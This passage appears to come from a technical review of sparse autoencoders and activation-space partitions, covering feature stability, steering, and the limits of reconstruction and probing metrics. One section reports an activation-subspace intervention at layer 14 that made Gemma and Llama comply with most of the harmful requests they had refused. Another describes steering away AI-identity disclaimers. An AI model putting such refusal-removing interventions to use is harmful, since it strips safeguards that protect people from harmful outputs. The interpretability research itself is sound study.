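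This is consistent with the 42%, because an average similarity and a share above a cut-off measure different things. If half the pairs had a similarity of 1 and the other half 0.6, the average would be 0.80, but only half would pass the 0.7 test. The runs that Song and colleagues compared agreed better, though, with 83% of pairs above 0.58. Their dictionary was half the size and described the residual stream instead of an MLP's output. They had also chosen the training settings that gave the highest consistency.

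The similarity score tracks meaning. A language model rated the similarity of paired latents' descriptions from 1 to 10. The average rating was 8.28 for pairs with a similarity score above 0.58 and 1.71 for pairs with the lowest scores.

The amount of training data also affects consistency. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders trained on less data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one design on Gemma-2-2B, 2.2% of latents met Paulo and Belrose's standard after 5 million tokens and 28.9% after 50 million, although reconstruction at 50 million was already close to the reference's.

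Even at 5 million tokens, the encoder and decoder pairings gave the same partner for 67% of latents, but shared starting weights may explain part of this agreement. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the latent has the same index number in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless the two runs began from the same weights. One of these pairs has an average similarity below 0.2, and its two latents have different descriptions. Paulo and Belrose raise a similar concern about Gemma Scope, a widely used collection of autoencoders. Its developers told them that every autoencoder in it started from the same seed, so agreement between its dictionaries is weaker evidence than it appears.

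### Why latents fail to reappear

Rare latents are the least reliable. In the Pythia autoencoders of Song and colleagues, latents active on fewer than about two tokens in a million had an average similarity of 0.51 to their partners, compared with 0.96 for the most frequent latents. An autoencoder has few examples from which to learn a rare direction, and learning it accurately reduces the training loss only slightly.

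Spare capacity also lowers agreement between training runs, even when there are true features to find. Song and colleagues generated artificial activations from 80 known directions and trained autoencoders with 160 latents. The known directions matched latents at an average similarity of 0.95, but latents from two runs matched each other at only 0.77. The first average includes only the best 80 latents and the second includes all 160, so the spare latents probably account for much of the difference. With 80 latents and 800 known directions, both scores were lower, at 0.75 and 0.60.

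Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, studied individual latents on a larger scale, training 96 TopK autoencoders, each with about 16,000 latents, on layer 7 of GPT-2. For each latent in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a direction with a similarity to it of at least 0.7. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but few latents were near that average. Most reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none.

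Removing the unstable latents barely affected reconstruction or next-word prediction, even when the team removed four times as many of them as stable latents to allow for their being active less often. An interpretation based only on the stable latents would therefore lose little of what the autoencoder captures. Descriptions of the unstable latents mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable latents.

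Gerasimov and colleagues argue that many unstable latents are different descriptions of the same part of the space. Suppose a feature occupies a plane. One run may describe the plane with two directions at right angles, and another with the same two directions rotated by 45 degrees. Each direction has a similarity of about 0.71 to its nearest counterpart, so it only just passes the test, and in a subspace with more dimensions it can easily fail. The columns of a mixture of factor analysers can be rotated in the same way.

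To test this idea, the team trained a classifier to tell unstable directions from the rest in one run. It worked almost as well on another run, so the unstable directions do tend to lie in the same places. They also spanned an effective dimension of 59–65% of the whole space, compared with about 80% for stable ones. This is weaker evidence than the classifier, because some overlap between runs is inevitable for subspaces this large. They cover more than 450 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, and even a random subspace of that size captures about 60% of a typical vector's squared length.

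Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, go further and argue that a fixed set of true features would produce just this mixture of stable and unstable latents. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a sparse dictionary too small to hold every feature learns the most common ones, and a larger dictionary keeps these and adds rarer ones. For example, if trees usually stand beside pavements, a small dictionary might save space by using a single direction for "tree beside a pavement". But it would need a second direction to describe a tree on its own, so separate directions for trees and pavements soon become more efficient. Separating them doesn't make a partition more efficient in this way, because a partition can give each combination its own region but can't add two regions together.

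The theory predicts that latents from small dictionaries will reappear in larger ones. Peng and colleagues tested this on two models that turn a whole text into a single vector. About 70% of the latents in their 4,096-latent autoencoders had matches in all five larger sizes, up to 131,072. When the team trained autoencoders on different kinds of text, any two shared between 26% and 59% of their latents. With principal component analysis (PCA) instead, most pairs shared no directions, and none shared more than 15%.

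PCA would pass any seed test because it has no random starting point and so returns the same directions every time it runs on the same data. But its directions change with the data, so passing a seed test doesn't show that a method will find the same directions in other data. Changing the training text is a harder test, and autoencoders did much better than PCA on it. This is good evidence that some latents capture more than the peculiarities of one data set, though common properties of text would probably also produce similar clusters in different collections.

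### Regions rebuilt in five orders

Exemplar Partitioning has no random weights, but its dictionary depends on the order of the activations because the first one processed in an area becomes the exemplar there. Rumbelow tested this by building five dictionaries on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B at each of three distance thresholds, with the activations in a different order each time. She matched the regions of each pair of dictionaries with the Hungarian algorithm, using the cosine similarity between region means. A region's stability is its average similarity to its matches in the other four dictionaries.

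She also looked for a way to predict stability from a single dictionary. Let |C| be the number of members in a region, and let c be their coherence, the length of the average of their vectors after centring and scaling. Coherence is 1 if every member points the same way and falls as they spread out. She combined the two numbers as

D = log₁₀(|C|c²)

A region with 1,000 members and a coherence of 0.8 has D = log₁₀(640) = 2.81. One with five members and a coherence of 0.95 has D = log₁₀(4.51) = 0.65. The second region is tighter, but its mean is less certain because it is based on only five examples.

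| Threshold percentile | Average number of regions | Stability, lowest fifth by D | Stability, highest fifth by D | Rank correlation of D with stability | The same for member count alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,934 | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 1,237 | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| 8 | 303 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

Researchers can use D to rank regions without building a second dictionary. But the last two columns show that nearly all of its success comes from the number of members in each region. A large region's mean may be stable simply because it averages many activations, whether or not those activations form a natural group.

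These similarities are also hard to judge. When a build stops, nearly every activation lies within the threshold distance of some exemplar. This is true of all five dictionaries, so a region in one will usually have a fairly close neighbour in another, even if the activations form a smooth cloud with no clumps. Arbitrary cuts might therefore also reach a similarity of 0.6. Von Luxburg describes a suitable control, which is to shuffle the values in each dimension separately, cluster the shuffled data and measure stability again. Real regions should score clearly higher than regions found in the shuffled data.

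A more basic limitation is that the test compares the regions' means and not their members. For clusterings C and C′ of the same n points, von Luxburg gives a measure of how many points change region:

d(C, C′) = min_π (1/n) Σ_i 1[C(x_i) ≠ π(C′(x_i))]

Here π relabels the regions of C′ to match those of C as well as possible, and the bracket equals 1 for each point whose labels still differ. Two dictionaries could have similar means and still assign many activations near the borders to different regions. Rumbelow acknowledges that the borders move when the order changes, and that this instability may be irreducible where activations are evenly spread. Her test therefore shows that the centres of large regions tend to recur, but not that the whole partition does.

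### Latents compared with regions

If autoencoders and partitions both find real units, some of those units should be the same. Rumbelow compared her regions with about 16,000 latents from a Gemma Scope autoencoder for the same layer. For each region, she ranked several hundred thousand tokens by the similarity of their activations to the region's mean and kept the top 100. For each latent, she kept the 100 tokens on which it had the highest values. The overlap score is twice the number of tokens the lists share, divided by their combined length. A score above 0.5 counts as a strong match, or more than 50 shared tokens when both lists are full.

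At most 19.7% of regions had a strong match, in a dictionary with 203 regions. The share was 10.9% in a dictionary with 20,295. The smaller dictionary's regions matched 0.3% of the latents, and the larger dictionary's matched 6.7%. About 2,200 regions in the larger dictionary had a strong match, but they matched only about 1,100 latents, an average of two regions per latent. This is expected if a partition divides a feature among regions according to what else is in the activation.

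The methods could be finding the same concepts despite the low overlap. A latent active on 1% of 400,000 tokens is active 4,000 times, so its top 100 examples are a small fraction of its uses. Two detectors for the same concept could easily rank different examples highest. Autoencoders trained with different seeds don't agree very well with each other either, so perfect agreement with a partition was unlikely.

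As on AxBench, the scores use each region's mean as a direction and ignore region membership, so the test compares two sets of directions. A test of the partition itself would compare the tokens in each region with the tokens on which each latent is active.

### A round trip through another model

Different networks have different activation spaces, so researchers can't compare their directions or region means by cosine similarity. Rumbelow compared their regions through prompts. She started with a region in Gemma, took the prompt that produced its exemplar, and found the Llama region that contained the same prompt. She then took the Llama region's exemplar prompt and found the Gemma region that contained it. She counted the two regions as a match only if this was the Gemma region she had started with.

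Rumbelow used the prompts from her study of harmful requests. Averaged over all pairs of layers, 34.5% of Gemma regions completed the round trip before instruction tuning and 32.4% did afterwards. For regions that contained only harmful prompts, the share rose from 19% to 44%. At the layers where each tuned model best separated harmful from benign prompts, 25 of Gemma's 37 harmful regions completed the round trip. When she kept the regions but paired the two models' prompts at random, about three regions did so on average, and no more than 11 did in any of 2,000 trials.

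Chance therefore can't explain the agreement, but the prompts might, because both models read the same text and any two systems that group requests by topic would agree to some extent. Running the round trip from one model's regions through word clusters and back would show how much agreement the text alone can produce. Rumbelow's word-clustering baseline for harmful prompts didn't include this test. The prompts are less able to explain the rise for harmful regions, because they were the same before and after tuning.

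### The same test on a random network

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) asked how much of an autoencoder's apparent success depends on the network having learned anything. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with randomised weights. In some copies, they replaced every weight with noise with the same mean and variance as the original weights. In others, they kept the trained vectors for individual tokens and randomised the rest.

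A language model described each of 100 latents per autoencoder, then used the description to judge whether marked tokens in new texts activated the latent. In many settings, especially in the larger models, latents from random networks scored about as well as those from trained networks. Reconstruction scores were often similar too. The judgment scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave every token a new random vector each time it occurred.

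Heap and colleagues suggest that much of the structure comes from the text itself. Words recur, most words are rare, and a random network can preserve this pattern without learning anything. A latent that responds to a particular word is then easy to describe. But in the trained networks, latents responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, while those from random networks stayed tied to one or a few tokens. High interpretability scores therefore don't show that an autoencoder has found something the network learned. Latents that respond to many different words with a common meaning are more convincing evidence.

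A seed test wouldn't reveal this problem. A random network's activations are just as fixed as a trained network's, so an autoencoder could recover the same word latents from them every time. The same problem applies to regions, especially narrow ones that contain activations for only one word, because those activations would probably lie close together in a random network too. Janiak and colleagues included random networks as a control in their interpolation experiments, and the sharp jumps between activations appeared only in trained models.

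### When a label fails to predict an effect

A label usually comes from the inputs that activate a unit most strongly. If the label also describes what the unit does, changing the unit should change the output accordingly. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) argues that researchers often check this too narrowly, by pushing one latent at one typical strength. Its steering grid compares a single latent, a group of latents and random directions at each of many strengths.

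One latent in Qwen3-1.7B, a small chat model, was most active on disclaimers about being an AI. Without steering, the model gave such disclaimers in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. Adding more of the latent's direction should have made them more common, but at the highest strength they disappeared. At half that strength, the model answered in the voice of a contemplative philosopher, although only a minority of these answers were fully coherent. Steering a similar latent in Gemma-2-2B-it in the negative direction replaced the disclaimer with a collective "we", and the text stayed coherent.

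Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the label describes an activation regime and not a causal axis, meaning that it applies when the latent has its usual values and may not hold elsewhere along the same direction. This fits the idea that meaning depends on location in activation space. But the push that produced the philosopher was large, about a third as long as an average activation, so the model may have been outside the range it had learned to handle. The researchers also screened the 50 highest-ranked latents in Qwen and found no other coherent switch, partly because pushes strong enough to change the model's style had already damaged its text. It is therefore unknown how common such switches are.

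A second experiment used three latents for related themes, such as the philosophy of mind and a sense of wonder. Suppressing any one of them left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact. Suppressing all three at the same strength often produced sentences with placeholders instead of content. The combined push was nearly twice as long as a single one, so the researchers compared it with random pushes that distorted activations by the same amount. Under a strict test, placeholder text appeared in 7 of 72 outputs for the three latents, compared with 6 of 2,400 for random directions. The effect therefore depended on the directions, and it could not have been predicted from any of the three labels.

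Regions, like features, can be labelled accurately at layers where changing them has little effect on the model's behaviour. Rumbelow took the means of the regions that contained only harmful prompts, and replaced the part of each activation in the subspace spanned by these means with the benign regions' average. At layer 14, this made Gemma comply with 88% of harmful requests and Llama with 91%, when both had previously refused them all. At the layers where the regions best separated harmful from benign prompts, compliance reached only 22% for Gemma and 16% for Llama.

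This may be because "harmful" can be a correct label for a region that doesn't determine whether the model refuses. Of the 34 harmful prompts that Gemma answered without any intervention, 32 lay in regions that contained only harmful prompts, so the model appears to have represented the harm and answered anyway. The result at layer 14 also doesn't show that the borders of the regions matter, because the intervention used a subspace built from the region means, not region membership.

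### Stable for the wrong reasons

The red-and-French example shows how a method can pass a rebuild test and still miss a real feature. With two regions, k-means splits the four points by red every time, so its regions are stable, but no region ever represents French. If French added 3, as red does, instead of 1, both splits would be equally good, and different runs could produce either one. Red and French are real features in both versions, and only their relative size differs.

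Von Luxburg gives a similar example with three clusters, two of which are closer to each other than to the third. With only two regions, k-means always merges the close pair, so the result is stable even though the number of regions is wrong. *Selecting the Number of Clusters K with a Stability Trade-off* (2020) makes the same point. So a partition can be stable because the data has real clusters, even if those clusters don't correspond to separate features.

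A partition can be stable even when the data has no clusters. If points fill a long rectangle evenly, k-means with two regions will always cut it across the middle, because that cut minimizes the total squared distance from the points to the centers of their regions. The shape of the data and the method's bias toward compact regions produce the same border every time, although nothing separates the points on either side. If the points fill a disc instead, every diameter is an equally good cut, so small differences between samples determine which one k-means returns.

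When latents lie on a circle, no set of directions is more natural than another, so two runs can fail a one-to-one matching test even though both have found the same circle. Comparing the planes that groups of latents span would show that the runs agree. The instability shows that the way the latents divide the circle is arbitrary, but the circle itself may still be a feature that the network uses.

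## What reconstruction scores measure

Researchers have mostly compared autoencoder designs by how well they reconstruct activations. The same tests apply to a dictionary of regions, because it also replaces each activation with an approximation. A high score shows that the approximation is close by some measure, but doesn't establish that its pieces are features. Two training runs can produce different latents and still reconstruct activations equally well.

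### Four scores

Explained variance compares the error of the reconstructions with the spread of the activations:

1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

Here x̄ is the average activation and E is an average over activations. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and returning x̄ every time scores 0. Directions in which activations vary a lot affect the score more than others, whether or not the network uses them more.

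A rare feature has very little effect on a reconstruction score. If a feature adds a vector of length 1 and occurs on a share q of inputs, it contributes q(1 − q) to the variance. Eight features that each occur on half of the inputs contribute 2 in total, about the same as 2,000 features that each occur on one input in a thousand. If the features are independent and at right angles, a dictionary with only the eight common ones would explain half the variance and miss 99.6% of the features.

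Cosine similarity compares the directions of x and x̂ and ignores their lengths. It can be high for a useless reconstruction if activations share a large offset. Suppose the offset has length 10 and each activation differs from it by a perpendicular vector of length 3. A reconstruction that always returns the offset has a cosine similarity of 10/√109, or about 0.96, but an explained variance of 0.

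The other two scores put the reconstruction back into the network and measure what happens to its predictions. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a collection of tests for sparse autoencoders, define loss recovered as

(H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀)

H_orig is the model's normal prediction loss, H* is its loss with the reconstruction in place, and H₀ is its loss when the activation is replaced with zeros. Using zeros raises the loss so much that even a poor reconstruction scores well. If the three losses are 3, 3.5 and 13, the score is 0.95, yet the model typically gives the correct next token only about 60% of the probability it gave before. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) found that on Gemma-2-2B this score was near its maximum at every level of sparsity, so it hardly distinguishes between autoencoders.

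Loss recovered also depends only on the token that actually came next. A reconstruction could scramble the model's other guesses without changing the score. KL divergence would register the change, because it compares the original probabilities P with the new ones Q over all tokens t:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ_t P(t) log(P(t)/Q(t))

The KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities with and without the reconstruction is 0 only if the two sets agree. But it doesn't change when the reconstruction loses a feature that doesn't affect those probabilities. KL divergence and explained variance can also rank reconstructions differently. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) describes autoencoders trained to preserve the model's predictions. These tend to have a large squared error, and so a low explained variance, but a low KL divergence.

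All four scores measure only the reconstruction, not how the dictionary produced it. Karvonen and colleagues call the usual trade-off between sparsity and accuracy "necessary but not sufficient" for judging an autoencoder. They point out that an infinitely wide autoencoder with one active latent could in theory reconstruct everything perfectly and reveal nothing about the model. Such an autoencoder would amount to a partition with a separate region for every activation.

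### When one direction dominates

In the middle layers of many language models, a few of the numbers in an activation are enormous at certain tokens, often the first one. These massive activations stretch the cloud of activations along a single direction. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports that this direction held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in ten models.

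If w is its share, the unexplained variance splits into two parts:

U_total = w U_dominant + (1 − w) U_rest

U_total is the unexplained share of the total variance, and U_rest is the unexplained share of the variance outside the dominant direction. The autoencoders reproduced the dominant direction almost exactly, so U_total was close to (1 − w) U_rest. For Qwen-2.5-7B, autoencoders with 64 active latents explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. A dictionary that reproduced only the dominant direction would have explained 99.9% of the total variance.

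A very coarse partition could score well in the same way. If most activations lie near one value along the dominant direction and the massive ones lie near another, two regions are enough to capture most of the variance. A high score in such a layer is therefore not evidence for either sums of directions or regions.

The size of the problem varies between published dictionaries. Delisle and Tan found that the unexplained share was typically 2% to 5% higher outside the dominant direction for Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 autoencoders. It was about twice as high for Gemma Scope 2 and 99 times as high for Qwen Scope, though Qwen Scope's gap nearly disappeared when they excluded extreme activations. SAEBench excludes the special tokens that mark the beginning of a text, where some models' massive activations are concentrated, so its scores for Gemma-2-2B are probably not much inflated.

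### Ninety percent of twenty features

In the toy layer with 20 independent features, no direction dominates the variance. Each feature is present half of the time, and its direction has length 1 and is perpendicular to the others, so it contributes ½ × ½ = 0.25 to a total variance of 5. If a partition fixes b of the features, its region means are correct for those b and wrong by 0.5 for each of the others, so it explains b/20 of the variance. Explaining 90% this way requires fixing 18 features, which takes 2¹⁸ = 262,144 regions.

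A partition might score better by representing every feature with a small error instead of leaving two of them out. Rate-distortion theory, which relates the accuracy of a description to its length in bits, gives an upper bound on the possible improvement.

Suppose there are K regions, and let p_i be the share of a region's activations that have feature i. The region mean has the value p_i along that feature's direction, and the average squared error there is p_i(1 − p_i). Someone who knows only the region remains uncertain about the feature, by this many bits:

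h(p_i) = −p_i log₂ p_i − (1 − p_i) log₂(1 − p_i)

The 20 features together carry 20 bits, and the name of a region can supply at most log₂ K of them. The uncertainty that remains about the whole list can't exceed the sum of the uncertainties about the separate features. Averaging over activations therefore gives

log₂ K ≥ 20 − E[Σ_i h(p_i)]

To explain 90% of the variance, the average of p(1 − p) must be at most a tenth of 0.25, or 0.025. The entropy h is a concave function of p(1 − p), so for a given average error the remaining uncertainty is largest when the error is the same for every feature in every region. Solving p(1 − p) = 0.025 gives p ≈ 0.0257 and h(p) ≈ 0.172. The bound becomes

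log₂ K ≥ 20 × (1 − 0.172) ≈ 16.56

so no partition can explain 90% of the variance with fewer than about 96,000 regions. The bound doesn't guarantee that a partition of that size exists. By the same calculation, 203 regions could explain at most 48%.

The two kinds of partition would have the same explained variance, 90%, but quite different uses. The partition that fixes 18 features identifies them perfectly and gives no information about the other two. One that met the bound would identify each of the 20 features correctly about 97% of the time, but would get all 20 right for only about 59% of activations.

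Directions need far fewer units to reach the same score:

| Description | Units to learn | Active units | Bits per activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 directions, each on or off | 18 | 9 on average | 18 |
| Regions that fix the same 18 features | 262,144 | 1 | 18 |

The number of units indicates how much a researcher has to learn and label. The number of active units is how many labels it takes to describe one activation, and the number of bits limits how much information the description can carry. Directions need fewer units, regions need fewer active units, and both use the same number of bits because they encode the same 18 answers. Reporting only one of these numbers can therefore make either method look better.

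### What 203 regions keep

Rumbelow ran SAEBench on a dictionary of 203 regions from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. To reconstruct an activation a, her method subtracts the centre μ, chooses the region whose unit-length vector b is most similar to the result, and computes

â = μ + max((a − μ)·b, 0) b

The reconstruction keeps the activation's region and the length of its projection onto b, so two activations in the same region can have different reconstructions. This has the form of an autoencoder with one active latent. Replacing every activation in a region with the same point would probably score lower.

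The vector b can be the region's mean or its exemplar:

| Score | Region means | Exemplars |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.531 | 0.496 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.703 | 0.652 |
| Loss recovered | 0.524 | 0.455 |
| KL score (1 means unchanged predictions) | 0.540 | 0.469 |

Explaining half the variance with one vector per activation is a respectable result, but recovering only half the loss is a poor one. If replacing the activations with zeros raised the loss by 10, as in the earlier example, replacing them with these reconstructions would raise it by almost 5, and the model would be close to useless.

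Sparse autoencoders reconstruct much better, but they use more active units. The available scores come from different models and layers, so they give only a rough comparison:

| Dictionary | Active units | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rumbelow, 203 regions | 1 | 53% of variance; 0.52 of loss recovered |
| Fel and colleagues, DINOv2 | 8 | More than 88% of variance |
| Delisle and Tan, several language models | 64 | 67–88% of variance outside the dominant direction |
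| Ghosh and colleagues, one reference autoencoder | 216 | 0.984 of loss recovered |

The last score hardly depended on the amount of training data. With a tenth as much, Ghosh and colleagues still recovered 0.980 of the loss.

The extra active units carry a lot of information. Delisle and Tan's autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B had 9,216 latents, and identifying which 64 are active takes about 547 bits, before counting their values. Identifying one of Rumbelow's 203 regions takes less than 8 bits, plus one value. Her largest dictionary for the same model has 20,295 regions, more than twice the autoencoder's number of latents, but identifying one still takes only about 14 bits. The large gap in reconstruction is therefore partly due to how much information each method is allowed to record. Karvonen and colleagues recommend testing autoencoders at several levels of sparsity, because many scores change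 with the number of active latents. Comparisons with partitions should also report the number of bits.

### Reading labels from regions

Rumbelow's probing tests do use pure assignment. For each text, a linear classifier receives the share of tokens that fall in each region, and tries to predict labels such as a person's profession, the topic of a news story or a programming language. For comparison, another classifier receives the average of the text's raw activations. These are the average accuracies, with regions assigned by nearest exemplar:

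| What the classifier receives | All coordinates | One coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 0.959 | 0.652 |
| 203 regions | 0.786 | 0.641 |

With one coordinate, the regions score almost as high as the raw activations. But the raw score is easy to match, because a single coordinate of the residual stream needn't represent anything in particular. Karvonen and colleagues found that every autoencoder they tested at this layer clearly beat their single-coordinate baseline of 0.65. A typical label therefore doesn't correspond closely to any one of the 203 regions.

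With all coordinates, 203 regions reach 82% of the raw activations' accuracy. The ratio rises to 85% with 1,193 regions, 89% with 5,129 and 90.5% with 20,295. These ratios overstate how much the regions retain, because guessing alone gets many answers right. If guessing is 50% accurate, 203 regions retain 62% of the raw activations' advantage over guessing, and 20,295 regions retain about 80%.

The classifier also combines the assignments of all the tokens in a text, so its input contains far more than 8 bits. It might recognise a computer program from the mixture of regions for brackets, variable names and indentation, even if no region represents "written in Python". A bag-of-words classifier works similarly, and one did almost as well as regions on AxBench. The probing results show that regions preserve information about the text, but not that each region captures one of the text's properties.

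### Whether autoencoder errors are unusually harmful

In 2024, the interpretability researcher Wes Gurnee found that replacing an activation with its autoencoder reconstruction changed the model's predictions much more than replacing it with a random point at the same distance from the original. This suggests that autoencoders make unusually harmful errors, and that what they fail to reconstruct is not just noise that the model ignores.

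Lee and Heimersheim confirmed the gap in GPT2-small but questioned the comparison. Gurnee chose random points equally in all directions, whereas real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. If later layers used only 77 of the 768 dimensions, a random change would have about a tenth of its squared length in those dimensions. An error of the same length confined to those dimensions would change the part of the activation that later layers use about three times as much.

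For a fairer baseline, Lee and Heimersheim generated pairs of artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones, and moved each real activation along the difference between the two artificial ones. Heimersheim and Mendel's earlier comparison was flawed because it moved each real activation towards an artificial one. This also subtracts part of the original activation, which has a large effect of its own.

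At layer 6, and at nearly every level of sparsity, the autoencoders' errors changed the predictions about as much as the new baseline did. This removes most of the support for the claim that the errors are *unusually* harmful, at least at that layer, but they still do as much damage as a typical difference of the same size between activations. Results at other layers varied considerably.

The new baseline also weakens an argument that the model uses the latents. Pushing an activation along a latent's direction always changed the predictions more than pushing it in a uniformly random direction. Compared with the better baseline, though, some autoencoders' latents had a larger effect and others a smaller one. Latents from dictionaries with fewer active units had larger effects.

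The errors are also partly systematic. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* found that a linear function of the original activation could predict about half of the error vector and more than 90% of its norm. Larger autoencoders mostly did poorly on the same contexts as smaller ones. The predictable part may contain features the autoencoder hasn't learned, while the rest may include errors the autoencoder introduces. If so, the unexplained variance doesn't simply measure how many features are missing.

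### Whether activations are sparse sums at all

An autoencoder assumes that activations are sparse sums and then looks for the best one. Deng, Tao and Benton (2023), in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, tried to test the assumption itself. They approximated activations x as sums Φα, where the columns of Φ are feature vectors of length 1 and α lists how much of each vector to add. Their main measure, the normalised loss, is

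(‖x − Φα‖² + λ‖α‖₁) / (λ‖α‖_∞)

with the numerator and the largest coefficient each averaged over activations. ‖α‖₁ is the sum of the coefficients, which can't be negative, and ‖α‖_∞ is the largest one. If the reconstruction is perfect and three features are active at strength 2, the measure is 6/2 = 3, the number of active features. An imperfect reconstruction raises it.

The measure matched the true number of active features in artificial sparse sums up to about 20, then levelled off. It also separated three sparse data sets from three that weren't sparse sums. Deng and colleagues then applied it to the token embeddings (the vectors a model starts with) of BERT, TinyStories, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo models. The embeddings all scored much lower than Gaussian noise, as sparse sums should. Every layer of four small BERT models also scored much lower than noise, with the lowest scores in the first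 and last layers.

This was early evidence that a sparse description fits activations better than it fits noise. However, the team warned that the test may fail when features far outnumber dimensions, as superposition predicts they do, because sums of features then start to look Gaussian.

The test also can't distinguish sums of feature vectors from a partition of activation space. If activations formed tight clusters, each cluster's centre could serve as a feature vector. Each activation would then count as an extremely sparse sum, with only one term, and the measure would be close to 1. The result therefore counts against activations being spread smoothly, without structure, but it doesn't favour directions over regions.

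Later work has supported part of the assumption. Delisle and Tan compared their autoencoders with principal component analysis, with 64 coefficients each. The autoencoders left less variance unexplained outside the dominant direction, even when principal component analysis could adapt its choice of components. Sparse dictionaries thus capture something that the main axes of variation miss. But the autoencoders still left 12% to 33% of that variance unexplained, so 64 latents from a dictionary of that size aren't enough.

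Sparsity is also limited evidence. Autoencoders often reconstruct the activations of networks with random weights about as well as those of trained networks. Giglemiani and colleagues combined latents in new ways, and the resulting activations lacked the plateaus of real ones.

### Good scores from the wrong features

Artificial data let researchers compare a reconstruction with the features that produced the activations. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, 2026) tested four autoencoder designs this way. Three of them explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features. Variance depends mostly on strong and common features, so missing rare ones may account for part of the gap, as in the example with eight common features. An autoencoder can also mix several features in one latent and still reconstruct their usual combinations.

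*SynthSAEBench* (2026) made artificial features increasingly correlated and trained autoencoders with 25 active latents on the resulting data. As correlation increased, explained variance rose for nearly every autoencoder design, but the latents became slightly worse at detecting individual features. This makes sense because one latent can cover two features that usually occur together, which helps reconstruction but mixes the features.

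Training for sparsity can produce the wrong latents. Karvonen and colleagues describe feature absorption, which arises when one feature implies another. Every pig is a mammal, so latents for "pig" and "mammal" should both be active on the word "pig". Training can make one fewer latent active by adding the mammal direction to the pig latent. The reconstruction stays the same, but the mammal latent now means "mammal, except pig". Such a latent resembles a region in a partition, because it represents a combination of features rather than a single one.

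Two methods can also have nearly identical reconstruction scores but differ in which latents are important. Delisle and Tan trained autoencoders on GPT-2 with five random seeds, and only 6.4% of the 50 latents whose removal did the most damage had a match in another run. Many of these latents jointly reconstructed the dominant direction, and different runs divided it among their latents differently. Adding a small penalty on the latents' values raised the share with a match to 94.9%, while the unexplained variance outside the dominant direction barely changed, from 13.94% to 13.87%.

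An autoencoder can also reconstruct less accurately but do better on other measures. In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn general and specific latents together, reconstructed slightly worse than the best designs but did best on five of eight measures in the usual range of sparsity, including avoidance of absorption. Averages can hide local failures too. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (Gupte, Zhang and Khalili, 2026) notes that a score of 0.99 is possible even when 5% of latents behave wrongly, if the others compensate.

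Tests that go beyond reconstruction need controls too. Korznikov and colleagues fixed either the latents' directions or their patterns of activity at random values and trained the rest. On real activations, these partly random autoencoders nearly matched fully trained ones in interpretability (0.87 compared with 0.90) and sparse probing (0.69 compared with 0.72), and slightly beat them in causal editing. By contrast, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) found that a random projection with about 125 active units did much worse than a trained autoencoder on all six SAEBench tests it used. Even so, the random projection scored 0.744 on a reduced set of probing tasks. The tests can apparently distinguish a fully random dictionary from a trained one, but they may miss randomness in either the directions or the activity patterns if training can adapt the other.

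Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary contains the network's real features. It shows that the dictionary has kept information, but a method can reach a high score by reproducing one dominant direction, by storing combinations, or by having enough units and bits to approximate almost anything. The evidence is stronger when a dictionary outperforms random and clustered alternatives with the same number of bits, and stronger still when it recovers features that researchers have identified independently. Poor reconstruction is also informative, because a dictionary's units can't fully describe whatever it fails to reproduce. Rumbelow's 203 regions, for example, clearly omit much of what the model uses.
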